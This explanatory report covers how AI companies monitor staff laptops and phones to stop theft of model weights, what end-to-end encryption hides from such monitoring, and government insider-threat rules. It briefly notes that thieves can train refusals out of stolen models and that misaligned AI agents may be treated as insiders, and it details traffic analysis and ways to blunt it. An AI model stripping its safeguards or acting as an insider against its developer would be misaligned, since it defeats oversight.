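# Monitoring staff devices to prevent the theft of AI model weights: what can be detected under end-to-end encryption, and at what cost to privacy

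## Weights, insiders and monitored devices

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) monitor staff laptops and phones, partly to stop anyone from copying their models. The practice comes from ordinary corporate and government security, where employers have long recorded logins, file transfers and sometimes whole screens to try to catch leaks. AI companies have a particular reason to adopt it, because nearly everything they spend on a model goes into producing one set of files, the weights, which many employees need to work with. These employees also write to friends, doctors and lawyers, often through apps whose messages the employer cannot decrypt by monitoring its network.

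### Model weights

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output. The final values, called the model weights, determine how the model answers, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without the developer's help.

The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry, for *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report focuses on protecting the weights because the expensive parts of development, which are computing, training data and improvements in method, all go into producing them. Among the 2023 models it cites, GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief would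 still need hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might infer it from them.

Theft also ends the developer's supervision of the model, as Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, said in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A developer can monitor what customers ask of a model on its own servers, and can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who runs a stolen copy is not monitored and can train the refusals away. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model would soon lose its value as better ones appeared, Nevo agreed that this matters for economic competition between countries, though even there a theft might save the thief years. He said it matters much less for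 someone who wants to do harm, because a model that can do something terrible can still do it after a better one comes out.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares model weights with another secret, algorithmic insight, which is the knowledge of how to build or train a model. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The method can then improve every later model that person builds. The two also leak differently, because a method may be explained in a short conversation, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

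Companies keep weights on servers. RAND set out five security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker, and rules out copies on laptops from the second level up. A company still needs copies in more than one place for training, research, internal use and serving customers, and at level 2 researchers may also copy the weights to other servers without anyone keeping track. At level 3, the weights are confined to a few centrally managed locations, and even authorised staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Much existing software for debugging and for research into how models work does not meet this requirement, according to RAND, because it gives the user the full weights. RAND also suggests that no more than 50 people should work with the weights directly, in an isolated network, and that no more than 20 should be able to copy them.

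Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described more than 100 controls of its own in May 2025. Two people must authorise access to the weights, endpoint controls allow only approved programs to run, and the company limits how much data can flow out of the environments where the weights sit. Most of these measures try to prevent theft. Monitoring is a backup for cases where prevention fails or the person using the device has authorised access.

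Laptops are worth monitoring even if the weights never reach them, because they hold employees' login credentials and open sessions, and employees use them to send commands to the servers. A thief might also use a laptop to arrange a handover with somebody outside. If a transfer runs directly between a server and an outside machine, monitoring the laptop can reveal only the command that started it, so the company has to monitor the servers and the network as well.

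### Insiders

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". This includes contractors, repair staff and people who have left. For most of what follows, a narrower definition is enough, in which an insider is a person with authorised access to the company's systems, premises or information.

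A malicious insider intends to cause harm or to profit. CISA mentions personal gain and grievances such as a missed promotion. RAND adds ideology, and points out that a recruiter can pose as almost anyone. The recruiter may talk about transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or about slowing AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. Such an employee may copy files believing they are doing good, unaware that they are working for a foreign intelligence service.

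Careless insiders do not intend to steal anything. CISA distinguishes negligence, where someone knows a rule and ignores it, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a document to a competitor. Coerced insiders act under threat. According to RAND, even fairly minor criminals are capable of extortion, which often begins with a small favour that the extortionist later uses as leverage.

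The last case is the employee whose account or device someone else has taken over. The thief is strictly an outsider, but the login is valid, so the company's systems treat it as the employee's. CISA's page has no separate heading for coerced people or hijacked accounts, though practitioners increasingly add both. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, the security chief of the software firm SailPoint, said the distinctions are hard to draw in practice because malice, a mistake and a stolen account can look the same when the credentials are legitimate. Booth would also count AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own inside a company's network, as insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes a similar case for AI models that government agencies deploy. Both may well be right, but the conflict with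 privacy concerns only the human staff, because an AI agent has no private correspondence to protect.

Employers use endpoint monitoring against all of these cases, but it is more likely to succeed against some than others. For weight theft, the target is deliberate copying, whether by an employee or by someone who has hijacked an employee's account. Carelessness matters less directly. An employee is unlikely to send terabytes by mistake, but can expose a password or leave a forgotten copy on a poorly secured server. Hijackers are often detectable because they behave differently from the account's owner. Malicious or coerced employees are harder to detect because they know what normal work looks like, and much of what they do is normal work. Monitoring also cannot distinguish malicious employees from coerced ones, since both perform the same actions on the device and someone has to ask why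 they did so to learn the difference.

Nevo used a simple calculation to address whether a company could rely on choosing trustworthy people. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure of each one. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a chance of about 64 per cent that at least one does. The 2 per cent risk per person is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. If the risk were 0.1 per cent per person, the chance of a leak would fall to about 5 per cent. Even so, the calculation shows why RAND puts so much emphasis on reducing the number of people with access, and why vetting alone is not enough.

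RAND's level 3 is the first designed to stop insiders, and its measures against them are also meant to defend against impostors. The 2026 commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly that level. Software on a laptop has little chance of detecting something like the alleged attempt to plant a recording device at OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

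### Monitoring tools

Most monitoring of a laptop or phone depends on an endpoint agent, a program the employer installs that reports to a central system. It can run only on a managed device, one that the employer configures. An employee's own phone is usually unmanaged, and RAND's level 3 bars such phones from the company network unless they have the same controls. Commercial products often combine several of the functions below in one agent, but these functions collect very different data.

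*Endpoint detection and response* records what programs do, including which other programs they start, which files they change and which addresses they connect to. The system compares these events with known patterns of attack, and security staff can cut a suspect device off from the network. Vendors built it to find malicious software and intruders, so it is best suited to detecting hijacked accounts. It reveals a fair amount about a person's habits but usually little of what they write.

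*Data loss prevention* software checks email attachments, uploads and copies to USB drives for protected material. Its rules may refer to a confidentiality label, a pattern in the text, or a fingerprint (a short code computed from a protected file). When a transfer matches a rule, the software blocks or reports it. The software has to read the content to apply a rule about content, and it often keeps a sample of whatever set off the alert.

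*User activity monitoring* records what an identified person does on a device. Depending on its settings, it may capture keystrokes, take screenshots, and keep copies of chats and files. It gives investigators a fuller account of what happened than any other tool, but it also collects the most information unrelated to the company.

*Behaviour analytics* relies mostly on records collected by the other tools and by servers. It works out what is usual for a person or a group of colleagues and scores departures from it. A researcher who normally opens three code repositories during the day will get a high score if they open forty at night one week. They may be stealing, or they may have changed projects and have a deadline. Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training firm Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone being monitored is an authorised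 user doing a job.

The records these tools produce, from login times to screen captures, are called telemetry. Telemetry can be used for deterrence as well as detection. RAND wants employees to know that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because knowing this may deter someone who is tempted to steal them.

### Encryption

When a researcher uses a work laptop to write to a friend, how much a monitoring tool can read depends on where the tool runs and which kind of encryption protects the message.

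If the message goes by ordinary webmail, Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts it between the laptop and the mail provider's server, which decrypts it and can read it. Anyone on the network in between sees only metadata, such as the time, the size and the server's address. A laptop decides which servers to trust by checking their certificates, and an employer that controls the laptop can install its own certificate authority so that the laptop trusts certificates the employer issues. A company gateway can then decrypt the traffic, inspect it, encrypt it again and send it on. RAND's level 2 includes installing such certificate authorities as an example of monitoring software.

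End-to-end encryption closes that route. The sending device encrypts the message with keys that only the sending and receiving devices hold, so the messaging service passes along data it cannot read. A company gateway that removes the TLS layer still cannot read the message, because it has no key for the encryption underneath. The service can still see who wrote to whom and when, and some of this may also be visible on the network.

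Encryption of stored files protects the data on a lost laptop. Once the owner logs in, programs on the laptop, including an endpoint agent with the right permissions, can read the files as usual. Similarly, someone who steals a server's disk cannot read the encrypted weights on it, but an employee whose work requires the weights gets them in usable form.

In all these cases, the text is readable on the device while the researcher types it. An employer that wants to read messages therefore has a strong reason to monitor the device, and the spread of end-to-end encryption makes that reason stronger.

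### Whose privacy

People on several sides of this subject appeal to "privacy" but do not all mean the same thing by it. In a 2024 talk, Mark Paes of Carnegie Mellon University discussed both the threat that insiders pose to other people's privacy and the threat that insider-risk programmes pose to the insiders' own. For an AI company, it helps to separate three interests.

Screen captures and keystrokes can reveal things employees have reason to keep from their employer, such as an illness, a job search, a complaint about a manager or a plan to organise colleagues. RAND's level 2 bans personal use of work devices, which would keep some of this out of the records if employees comply and have another device for personal matters.

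The company has reason to keep its secrets from its own monitoring staff and from the vendors that supply the tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a glimpse of a screen can reveal a valuable insight. A system that records images of researchers' screens therefore builds an archive of such glimpses, and the people who run the archive become insiders themselves. RAND lists outside firms that handle data loss prevention alerts among the possible routes to theft. It also cites the 2022 breach of Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The hacking group Lapsus$ entered Okta through one of its vendors and reached 366 of those companies.

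Monitoring also affects outsiders who write to employees. A friend, spouse or journalist has signed no employment contract and has probably never seen the monitoring policy. They may have chosen an end-to-end encrypted app so that nobody else could read the exchange, and they cannot tell that the employee's device takes screenshots.

Collecting less content helps protect the employee's privacy, the privacy of people who write to the employee, and the company's research. These interests conflict over who should hold the records. An employee might prefer an independent body to keep the telemetry, out of a manager's reach, but the company would see that body as one more place from which its research could leak. Keeping everything in-house protects the research but leaves the employee and the people who write to them dependent on the employer's restraint. How far can a company protect each of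 these interests and still detect the theft of its weights?

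## What a monitor can see when messages are encrypted end to end

A company's ability to detect a theft without reading private messages depends partly on where it collects data. With end-to-end encryption, a message is readable only on the sending and receiving devices and travels between them in scrambled form, called ciphertext. An employer can install monitoring software, called an endpoint agent, on a work laptop and inspect traffic on the company network. It normally cannot access the messaging provider's server, which relays the message, or an unmanaged device such as the employee's own phone.

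*Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), a draft for the internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an "end" as whatever sends or receives the messages. An end may be a person, a device, or several devices that one person uses for the same conversation. Every other machine on the route is a relay, and the system is no longer confidential if any relay can decrypt the content. The draft expired in December 2023, but engineers commonly use the term in this sense. End-to-end encryption protects messages as they travel between the ends, but not from other software running at one of them.

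### The managed device

An endpoint agent with enough access can record text as the researcher types it, or read a file as the researcher attaches it, before the messaging app encrypts either. The agent learns little from the encryption step beyond which app is running, which server it connects to and how much data it sends. The text stays on the laptop afterwards because the app keeps the conversation history, and replies become readable there as they arrive.

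A monitor on a device can read messages without breaking the encryption. The journalist Micah Lee (2025) pointed out in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage ... can access plaintext chat logs* that messages have to be in plain text at an endpoint or nobody could read them. Chats from the encrypted messenger Signal sometimes turn up in court because someone searched a phone or laptop on which the app had already decrypted them. A messenger can encrypt its stored history too, but the app still needs the key, and the text still appears on the screen.

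An agent can also detect a suspicious transfer without reading any message. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* lists actions its agent can record, such as creating or renaming a file, copying one to a remote desktop session, or opening a protected file with an app on the employer's restricted list. If a messaging app opens a file of weights, security staff have reason to investigate, regardless of what the researcher wrote in the message. Such records reveal little about anyone's health or friendships. An employer can also have the agent scan content on the device and report only matches, though the agent still has to read everything it checks.

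People who design encrypted messengers tend to see such software as a problem. Knodel lists antivirus plug-ins, spam filters and fraud protection on the user's device as conflicting with the app's security and privacy, and offers no way to reconcile them.

### Limits set by operating systems and apps

On a Mac, a monitoring agent needs a separate permission for each sensitive kind of data, and the employer can grant only some of them. Apple's documented settings let an employer give a program access to all files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, without asking the user. For the screen, camera and microphone, the employer can only deny access. According to the device-management company Kandji, an employer can let ordinary users approve screen recording and keystroke monitoring, but the users must still give the approval themselves. macOS also shows a purple dot while a program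 records the screen. Proofpoint's *Screen Recording Policy*, the manual for one monitoring agent, explains how to suppress the pop-up alerts and, for older versions, how to rename the recording process, but renaming it does not remove the dot.

These rules hinder secret recording more than open recording, because an employer can still tell staff to approve the monitoring agent or hand back the laptop.

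Another permission, Accessibility, lets a program control the Mac and read what other programs display. It is meant for screen readers and similar aids, but monitoring agents also use it to identify the website or document in front of the user. Employers have been able to grant it without asking the user. According to Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates*, a page about pre-release software, macOS 27 instead shows the user a consent prompt that names the organisation and gives its reason. "Allow" is the default button, but the user can choose "Not Now".

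A customer of the data loss prevention product Digital Guardian reported on Apple's developer forum that employees kept getting permission prompts, and an Apple engineer confirmed that macOS 27 removes the old method (*PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*). Developers of monitoring software complained in a second thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, that employees could now decline monitoring that their company required. The engineer replied, "We really want the user to be in control here." Test results varied between beta versions. One developer found that the Mac accepted the employer's old settings but did not apply them, so an audit would have shown a permission that the agent did not have. Others found that the old settings still worked until the user switched the permission off.

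An employer can still monitor some browser activity on a Mac when its monitoring software lacks the accessibility permission. Microsoft warns in *Prepare for the macOS Golden Gate (version 27) accessibility permission change* (2026) that its agent may then lose visibility into activity in Safari, Chrome and Firefox. Microsoft will treat all three as forbidden browsers on these Macs and apply its upload rules whatever the destination, which it says may cause more false alarms. Its own browser, Edge, is unaffected. Administrators can see which Macs have the permission turned off, so an employee cannot turn it off unnoticed.

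Apps can also restrict what other software captures. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows 11 app by default, in response to Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The block probably also blanks the chat in an employer's screen recording if the recorder relies on the same Windows functions, but it does not prevent keystroke logging. Signal's *Screen Security* adds that the user can turn the setting off, and that it does not stop anyone from taking a screenshot on the other person's device.

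### The company network and TLS inspection

A message is already encrypted when it reaches the company network, and storing the traffic to decrypt later does not help much. Knodel counts forward secrecy among the necessary properties of end-to-end encryption. With forward secrecy, the apps regularly replace their keys and destroy the old ones, so someone who takes the current keys from a laptop cannot use them to read traffic recorded last month.

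TLS inspection, the decryption of traffic at a company gateway, exposes ordinary webmail but removes only the outer layer of encryption from an end-to-end encrypted message. For *Drawing the LINE* (2026), a security analysis of the messaging app LINE, researchers captured about 15 minutes of their own one-to-one chats and decrypted the TLS layer. The text of the messages was still encrypted, but the message structure included the creation time, delivery time, an identifier and a sequence number. A gateway in the same position would get a more precise log of a conversation than it could build from packet sizes, but it could not read the text.

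Many messengers use certificate pinning, which often prevents the employer from inspecting the connection. A pinned app accepts only certificates that its developer has approved, so it rejects the employer's substitute even though the laptop trusts it. *An Empirical Comparison of Security and Privacy Characteristics of Android Messaging Apps* (2026) reports that pinning is extensive in this category of app and makes network traffic especially hard to obtain in readable form, even with specialised tools. The employer must then either let the connection through uninspected or block the messenger.

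Inspection also creates a security risk. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) announced guidance on TLS inspection from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The advisory, which Schneier (2019) quoted in *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection*, identifies the main danger as abuse of the certificate authority inside the inspection system. An intruder who controls this authority can issue certificates that every company laptop trusts and use them to sign malicious code. An AI company that inspects all its traffic to protect the weights must therefore defend the inspection system almost as carefully as the weights.

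The case for inspecting traffic is stronger between a company's own servers, where the company controls both ends and private correspondence is rare. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes methods for this setting, including breaking and inspecting connections in transit and decrypting copies of the traffic with keys that the company manages for a limited time.

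### Traffic analysis

An observer who cannot decrypt messages can still see metadata. Knodel lists network addresses, user identifiers, group memberships, and the date, time and size of messages, and observes that metadata is often as sensitive as content. *Conformal Prediction for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of somebody who regularly exchanges bursts of messages late at night. An observer can guess that they are talking to particular people before bed, and over time can infer when they sleep and perhaps who their closest friends are. On a company network, the address attached to those bursts is usually that of the messaging service's server, so the observer needs further evidence to identify the friends, though not to infer the sleeping pattern.

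Traffic analysis infers what a person is doing online from the size, timing and direction of encrypted data. Studies cited in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) identified the website a person was visiting with 91 to 95 per cent accuracy, and the app in use with over 90 per cent. Those figures come from closed settings, in which the observer knows in advance every site or app that might appear. Identification is harder on the open internet. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024) notes that TLS 1.3, the current version, offers padding, extra data that conceals a message's true length, but gives no specific guarantee of protection against traffic analysis.

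*Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications* (Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an observer can tell who belongs to a particular channel, a chat in which administrators post to many readers. The observer in the paper is a government tapping an internet provider, but an employer recording traffic on its own network has much the same view of its staff.

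The observer first records the time and size of each message in the channel, either by joining it or by capturing the traffic of a known member. A photo or video produces a burst of full-sized packets, so the observer can pick out the bursts in another user's traffic and compare them with this record. In the simpler of the study's two detectors, a burst matches a channel message if it falls within 3 seconds of the message and within 10 kilobytes of its size. The detector flags the user if the fraction of the channel's messages that have a match reaches a chosen threshold.

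A message had a match 92.1 per cent of the time for a genuine member on a slow connection, and 0.2 per cent of the time for an unrelated user. Suppose a channel carries three messages and the detector flags anyone with at least two matches. If matches are independent, it flags a genuine member with probability 3 × 0.921² × 0.079 + 0.921³, or about 98 per cent, and an unrelated user about 12 times in a million. Error rates in the live tests were higher, but the calculation shows why a handful of large messages can be enough to identify a member.

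The slower detector compares the overall shape of the two traffic records. Bahramali and colleagues modelled normal use on a day of messages from each of 1,000 public Telegram channels. They tested the detectors on 500 live channels, using only their own accounts as targets. With 15 minutes of traffic, the slower detector found 94 per cent of the true links and falsely linked 0.1 per cent of unrelated pairs. With an hour of traffic, the false-link rate fell to about 0.005 per cent. Signal and WhatsApp have no public channels of this kind, so the team set up private ones there, imitated the rhythm of Telegram channels, and got comparable results.

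Users can make detection less accurate, with some overhead. Sending the traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) and mixing it with web browsing cut detection from 93 to 70 per cent, and adding 17 per cent dummy messages cut it to 62 per cent. *Metadata-private Messaging without Coordination* (2025) describes systems that make everyone's traffic look the same. Most require two people to agree before every conversation and to coordinate their messages, which few users of an ordinary chat app would accept.

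The results apply to broadcast channels, and each test account was in only one. Bahramali and colleagues expected conversations between two people to have a different rhythm. The method also requires a record of the chat, which an employer looking for a thief would rarely have, because it would need to get the record before knowing that the chat existed. An employer could much more easily obtain a record of a channel in which employees discuss their pay. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a company that checked 2,000 employees who were not in the channel would falsely link about two of them to it. I don't expect many employers to try this, but collecting "only metadata" can still expose an employee's associations.

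### The provider's server

All the major messengers that Bahramali and colleagues surveyed route messages through central servers. With end-to-end encryption, the provider handles only ciphertext, but its servers can still learn who is talking to whom and when, and who owns or belongs to a channel. The provider does not necessarily keep this information. A US grand jury once demanded records on 37 phone numbers from Signal, and asked only when each account was created and when it last connected. In response to another subpoena, Signal wrote that it could supply those two timestamps but had no access to a user's messages, chat list, groups or contacts.

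Signal also has a feature called sealed sender, which hides the sender's identity from the server. *No safety in numbers* (2023) applies traffic analysis to groups that use it, though its results are theoretical and its simulations were still in progress.

Other companies may hold some of the same information. Alerts for new messages often reach a phone through a notification service that Google or Apple runs. *The Medium is the Message* (2024) examined what Android messengers send to Google's service. Of 16 apps that kept message contents from Google, seven still leaked metadata such as names, phone numbers or user identifiers, and the other nine leaked no personal information.

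An employer ordinarily gets none of these records unless it runs its own messaging server for staff. In that case, it can see who talks to whom, as the provider, in addition to what it can see on the laptop as the employer.

### Unmanaged devices

On an employee's own phone, the employer cannot read a message before or after it is encrypted. If the phone uses the company's Wi-Fi, the employer can still see the size and timing of the traffic and the addresses of the servers it connects to. If the phone uses a mobile connection, the employer cannot see these either.

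Many phones are only partly managed, because employees enrol them to receive work email. Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* distinguishes company-owned devices, over which the employer has more control, from personal ones, which employees enrol through a scheme called User Enrollment. Jamf (2022), which sells management software for Apple devices, compares the result to a work partition on the phone and quotes Apple's assurance that administrators cannot see personal information, usage data or logs. NCC Group's *iOS User Enrollment and Trusted Certificates* confirms that the employer can see the device's name, serial number and phone number, but is not supposed to see personal mail, Safari history or location. It adds that the employer can install root certificates on the phone. TLS inspection depends on such certificates, so the privacy of ordinary web traffic on an enrolled phone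 depends partly on the employer choosing not to inspect it.

If an employee links a personal messaging account to a work laptop, the laptop becomes another endpoint for every conversation on that account. Monitoring software on the laptop may then also capture private messages that the employee typed on their phone.

### A large file and a short text

Suppose a researcher sends a 40 GB file and a 2 KB text through the same end-to-end encrypted messenger. The file could be the weights of a small model or part of a large one. The text, about 350 words, could describe a training method. The example assumes an upload speed of 100 megabits per second and a messenger that accepts 40 GB attachments, although consumer messengers generally cap them well below that size.

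| Observation point | 40 GB file | 2 KB text |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent on a managed device | The file's name, size and contents, the app that opened it, and the upload | The text, if the agent captures keystrokes or the screen; otherwise only that the messenger was in use |
| Company network, no TLS inspection | About 40 GB going to the messenger's servers over 53 minutes | A few packets, hard to distinguish from the app's routine traffic |
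| Company network, with TLS inspection | The same volume, perhaps with message times and identifiers; contents still encrypted | Perhaps a time and an identifier; text still encrypted |
| Messaging provider's server | An encrypted attachment of about 40 GB, its time, and usually both accounts | An encrypted message of about 2 KB, its time, and usually both accounts |
| Unmanaged device on a mobile connection | Nothing from the device, though company systems may have recorded the file's transfer to it | Nothing |

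The 40 GB file is 20 million times the size of the text, and encryption does almost nothing to hide the difference. In the Telegram channels that Bahramali and colleagues recorded, texts averaged 307 bytes and never exceeded 4,095, while the largest video was 1.56 GB, about 1/25 the size of the file. The text is smaller than the 10-kilobyte margin of error in their simpler detector. A little padding could disguise the text, but disguising the file would require sending tens of gigabytes of dummy data on ordinary days.

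An employer can therefore detect the file being sent by monitoring network traffic, without learning what anyone wrote. To detect the 350 words of text, it would have to read the researcher's messages on the laptop, and it would still miss them if the researcher typed them from memory on a personal phone.

### Archiving clients and the TeleMessage breach

Phone operating systems isolate apps from each other, so a monitoring program on a phone usually cannot read another app's chats. Some employers, such as banks, must still keep records of staff messages. They can use an archiving client, a modified messenger that works like the original but also sends a copy of each message to an archive.

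The Israeli company TeleMessage sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat. In May 2025 a Reuters photograph showed Mike Waltz, until then the US national security adviser, using its Signal version. Lee analysed the source code of the Android app. Whenever a user sent or received a message, the app stored a readable copy in a second database on the phone and marked it as waiting for delivery. A background process then sent the copy to TeleMessage's archive server, which forwarded it, according to the customer's settings, to an email system, a file server or Microsoft 365. The company advertised end-to-end encryption from the phone to the customer's archive, but Lee found that TeleMessage's server received the chats in plain text.

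Signal's own encryption between the two phones worked as intended throughout. Whether the chats were still end-to-end encrypted depends on the definition. A defender of archiving could argue that they were, because the copy is made at an end, by an employer entitled to it, and no relay on Signal's route decrypts anything. Under Knodel's definition they were not, because the app must work for the end user alone, even if another party says that the user consented. The definition also treats any third-party access to content as a breach of what users expect. On that reading, an agent that takes screenshots of an unmodified Signal window also breaches those expectations.

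The copy was easy to steal. A hacker told Lee that getting in took "about 15 to 20 minutes", a remark that Dissent (2025) reproduced in *How the Signal Knockoff App TeleMessage Got Hacked in 20 Minutes*. 404 Media's *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* reported that the stolen data included the contents of some direct messages and group chats from all four modified apps, but not the messages of cabinet members or Waltz. Within days a second hacker broke in and TeleMessage suspended the service. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate.

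The breach came from a basic fault that let anyone on the internet download a snapshot of the archive server's working memory, which contained readable chats (Lee, 2025, *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*). The transparency group DDoSecrets later indexed 410 GB of these snapshots. The snapshots also held the names of senders, recipients and groups, with timestamps, according to SC Media's *Immense TeleMessage breach data indexed by DDoSecrets*. DDoSecrets offered the data only to journalists and researchers, because it contained personal information and conversations unrelated to government or corporate conduct. Lee later used the files to identify hundreds of customers, including the Washington police, JP Morgan and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

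When people wrote to TeleMessage users from the ordinary Signal app, their messages were archived because the recipient's employer had chosen to keep an archive. The senders had no way of knowing this, because the two apps look nearly identical and use the same Signal servers.

In a safer design, the app would encrypt each archive copy with a key that only the customer holds, so the vendor's server would store no readable messages. A break-in like this one would then have exposed senders and times but not the contents of the messages. The customer would still have to guard a readable archive, which at an AI company would contain whatever its researchers had told one another about their work.

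## How defence programmes justify close monitoring

US government agencies record what their staff type and see on computers that hold classified information, and officials openly defend the practice. Staff agree to the monitoring in writing, the government owns the computers, and lawyers and inspectors are supposed to check how analysts use the recordings. A company can buy the same software, but would find these conditions harder to reproduce.

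### The order, the standards and the directive

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of classified reports and diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks. Manning had authorised access to classified files, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* points out. In October 2011 President Obama signed *Executive Order 13587* (Federal Register, 2011), which requires any agency that operates or accesses classified computer networks to run a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) and gave it a year to write minimum standards.

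Obama issued the standards in November 2012, and they appear in *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, a collection from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC). The standards require an agency to appoint a senior official, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and monitor user activity on all its classified networks. The agency must also analyse the results together with records from its security, personnel and law enforcement offices.

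The standards were about half a year old when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret files. The Committee on National Security Systems issued the detailed technical requirements in February 2014 as Directive 504 (CNSSD 504). According to NCSC, the committee added an annex on privileged users in 2016. Privileged users, such as system administrators, can change settings and other people's access, and Snowden had been one.

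The government has never approved CNSSD 504 for public release, and NITTF lists it as "For Official Use Only". Outsiders know its content from official summaries, the fullest of which describes the 2014 version. The defence department's current instruction on insider threats, DoD (2024), cites a version from September 2021. The main requirements probably still apply, because NITTF's September 2024 guide repeats almost all of them.

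A federal regulation, 32 CFR part 117, also known as the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, extends the system to companies that handle classified information. The text in force in July 2026, published in the government's online eCFR, requires each of these contractors to run an insider-threat programme consistent with the order and the minimum standards. That clause does not mention keystrokes or screenshots, but the manual does require monitoring. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *insider threat program for licensees* lists user activity monitoring on any classified IT system among the manual's minimum standards. When the government investigates an employee, the contractor must hand over relevant security, cybersecurity and personnel records on request.

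### What agencies must be able to record

The directive, as NITTF's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* (2017) summarises it, requires user activity monitoring that can cover a person "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". Every agency needs five capabilities:

- keystroke monitoring
- capture of full application content, such as emails, chats, and data that a user imports or exports
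- screen capture
- file shadowing, which means tracking a document even after someone renames or moves it, and which commercial products often do by keeping a copy
- attribution of all these records to a specific user

NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists the first four and adds the ability to set triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when a user takes a specified action. Agencies should install the software on every endpoint that holds or accesses national security information, including computers with no network connection. Some agencies can also watch a user's screen almost live.

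Agencies already had a less intrusive option in the audit logs they must keep on these systems, which list logins, file changes, printing, uploads and attempts to switch off the logging. An analyst could learn from such a log that somebody printed 200 documents at night without seeing what they wrote to a colleague. The guide does not accept audit logs as a substitute because they normally lack keystrokes, screenshots and file contents, but this doesn't show that the extra content is necessary. On practical grounds, the guide argues that an analyst who can see what the user was doing can resolve an alert faster, which may also help innocent staff.

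Besides the recordings, analysts should have access to polygraph reports, financial disclosures, travel records and disciplinary files under the minimum standards. The 2024 guide's list of useful personnel records includes mental health records, deductions from pay to settle debts, and equal opportunity complaints. Agencies may also look at border crossings, bankruptcies, credit reports and some social media. DoD now counts possible violence, including self-harm, as an insider threat, so its programme covers more than leaks.

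### Who sees the recordings, and when

Under the minimum standards, only insider-threat staff who need monitoring results for their work may see them. The standards let each agency choose its own triggers, and NITTF advises having lawyers review them. An agency might set an alert for when an administrator uses special privileges after hours or somebody copies files to an external drive.

Analysts compare each alert with other records. A personnel file may show that the user has just changed jobs, which could explain why they opened unfamiliar files. If the concern passes a threshold set by the agency, staff open a preliminary inquiry and may refer the matter to a security office, an inspector general or the FBI. A trigger determines when an analyst reviews a user's activity, but the software may already have been recording it. NITTF's summary of the directive describes the collection as continuous.

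The recordings need protection too. NITTF's *Insider Threat Guide* (2017) says they often contain information that could damage someone's reputation. They also capture any secrets on the screen, so the guide advises classifying them at the level of the most sensitive material they contain. Many agencies have analysts sign non-disclosure agreements. Some keep the recordings on a separate network, and several have supervisors, colleagues or outside staff review the analysts' work. The guide also advises hiding the detailed trigger rules from the IT department, because most privileged users work there.

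The May 2025 arrest of Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, showed why agencies also need to monitor the analysts and their technical staff. According to an opinion article in Nextgov, *From trusted insider to threat* (2025), Laatsch allegedly tried to pass handwritten notes based on top secret material to someone he took for a foreign agent. Monitoring software can record which documents a person opens, but it cannot detect them copying the text onto paper.

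### The justification and the objections

The premises that justify monitoring this closely appear throughout the standards and guides, though no single official document sets out the whole case. Staff know about the monitoring and consent to it. It covers government systems, which nobody needs for their private life. People may see only what their work requires, so it is reasonable to ask about unusual access. Lawyers and inspectors keep the analysts within the law, and an employee who discovers wrongdoing can report it without leaking. If all of this is true, the monitoring does fairly little harm to honest staff.

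All staff with a security clearance sign an agreement consenting to monitoring on any of the agency's networks, classified or unclassified, and to the use of the results against them. A banner on the network also warns them that they may be monitored. The Justice Department's banner says users "should have no expectation of privacy", even for files on the computer's hard drive.

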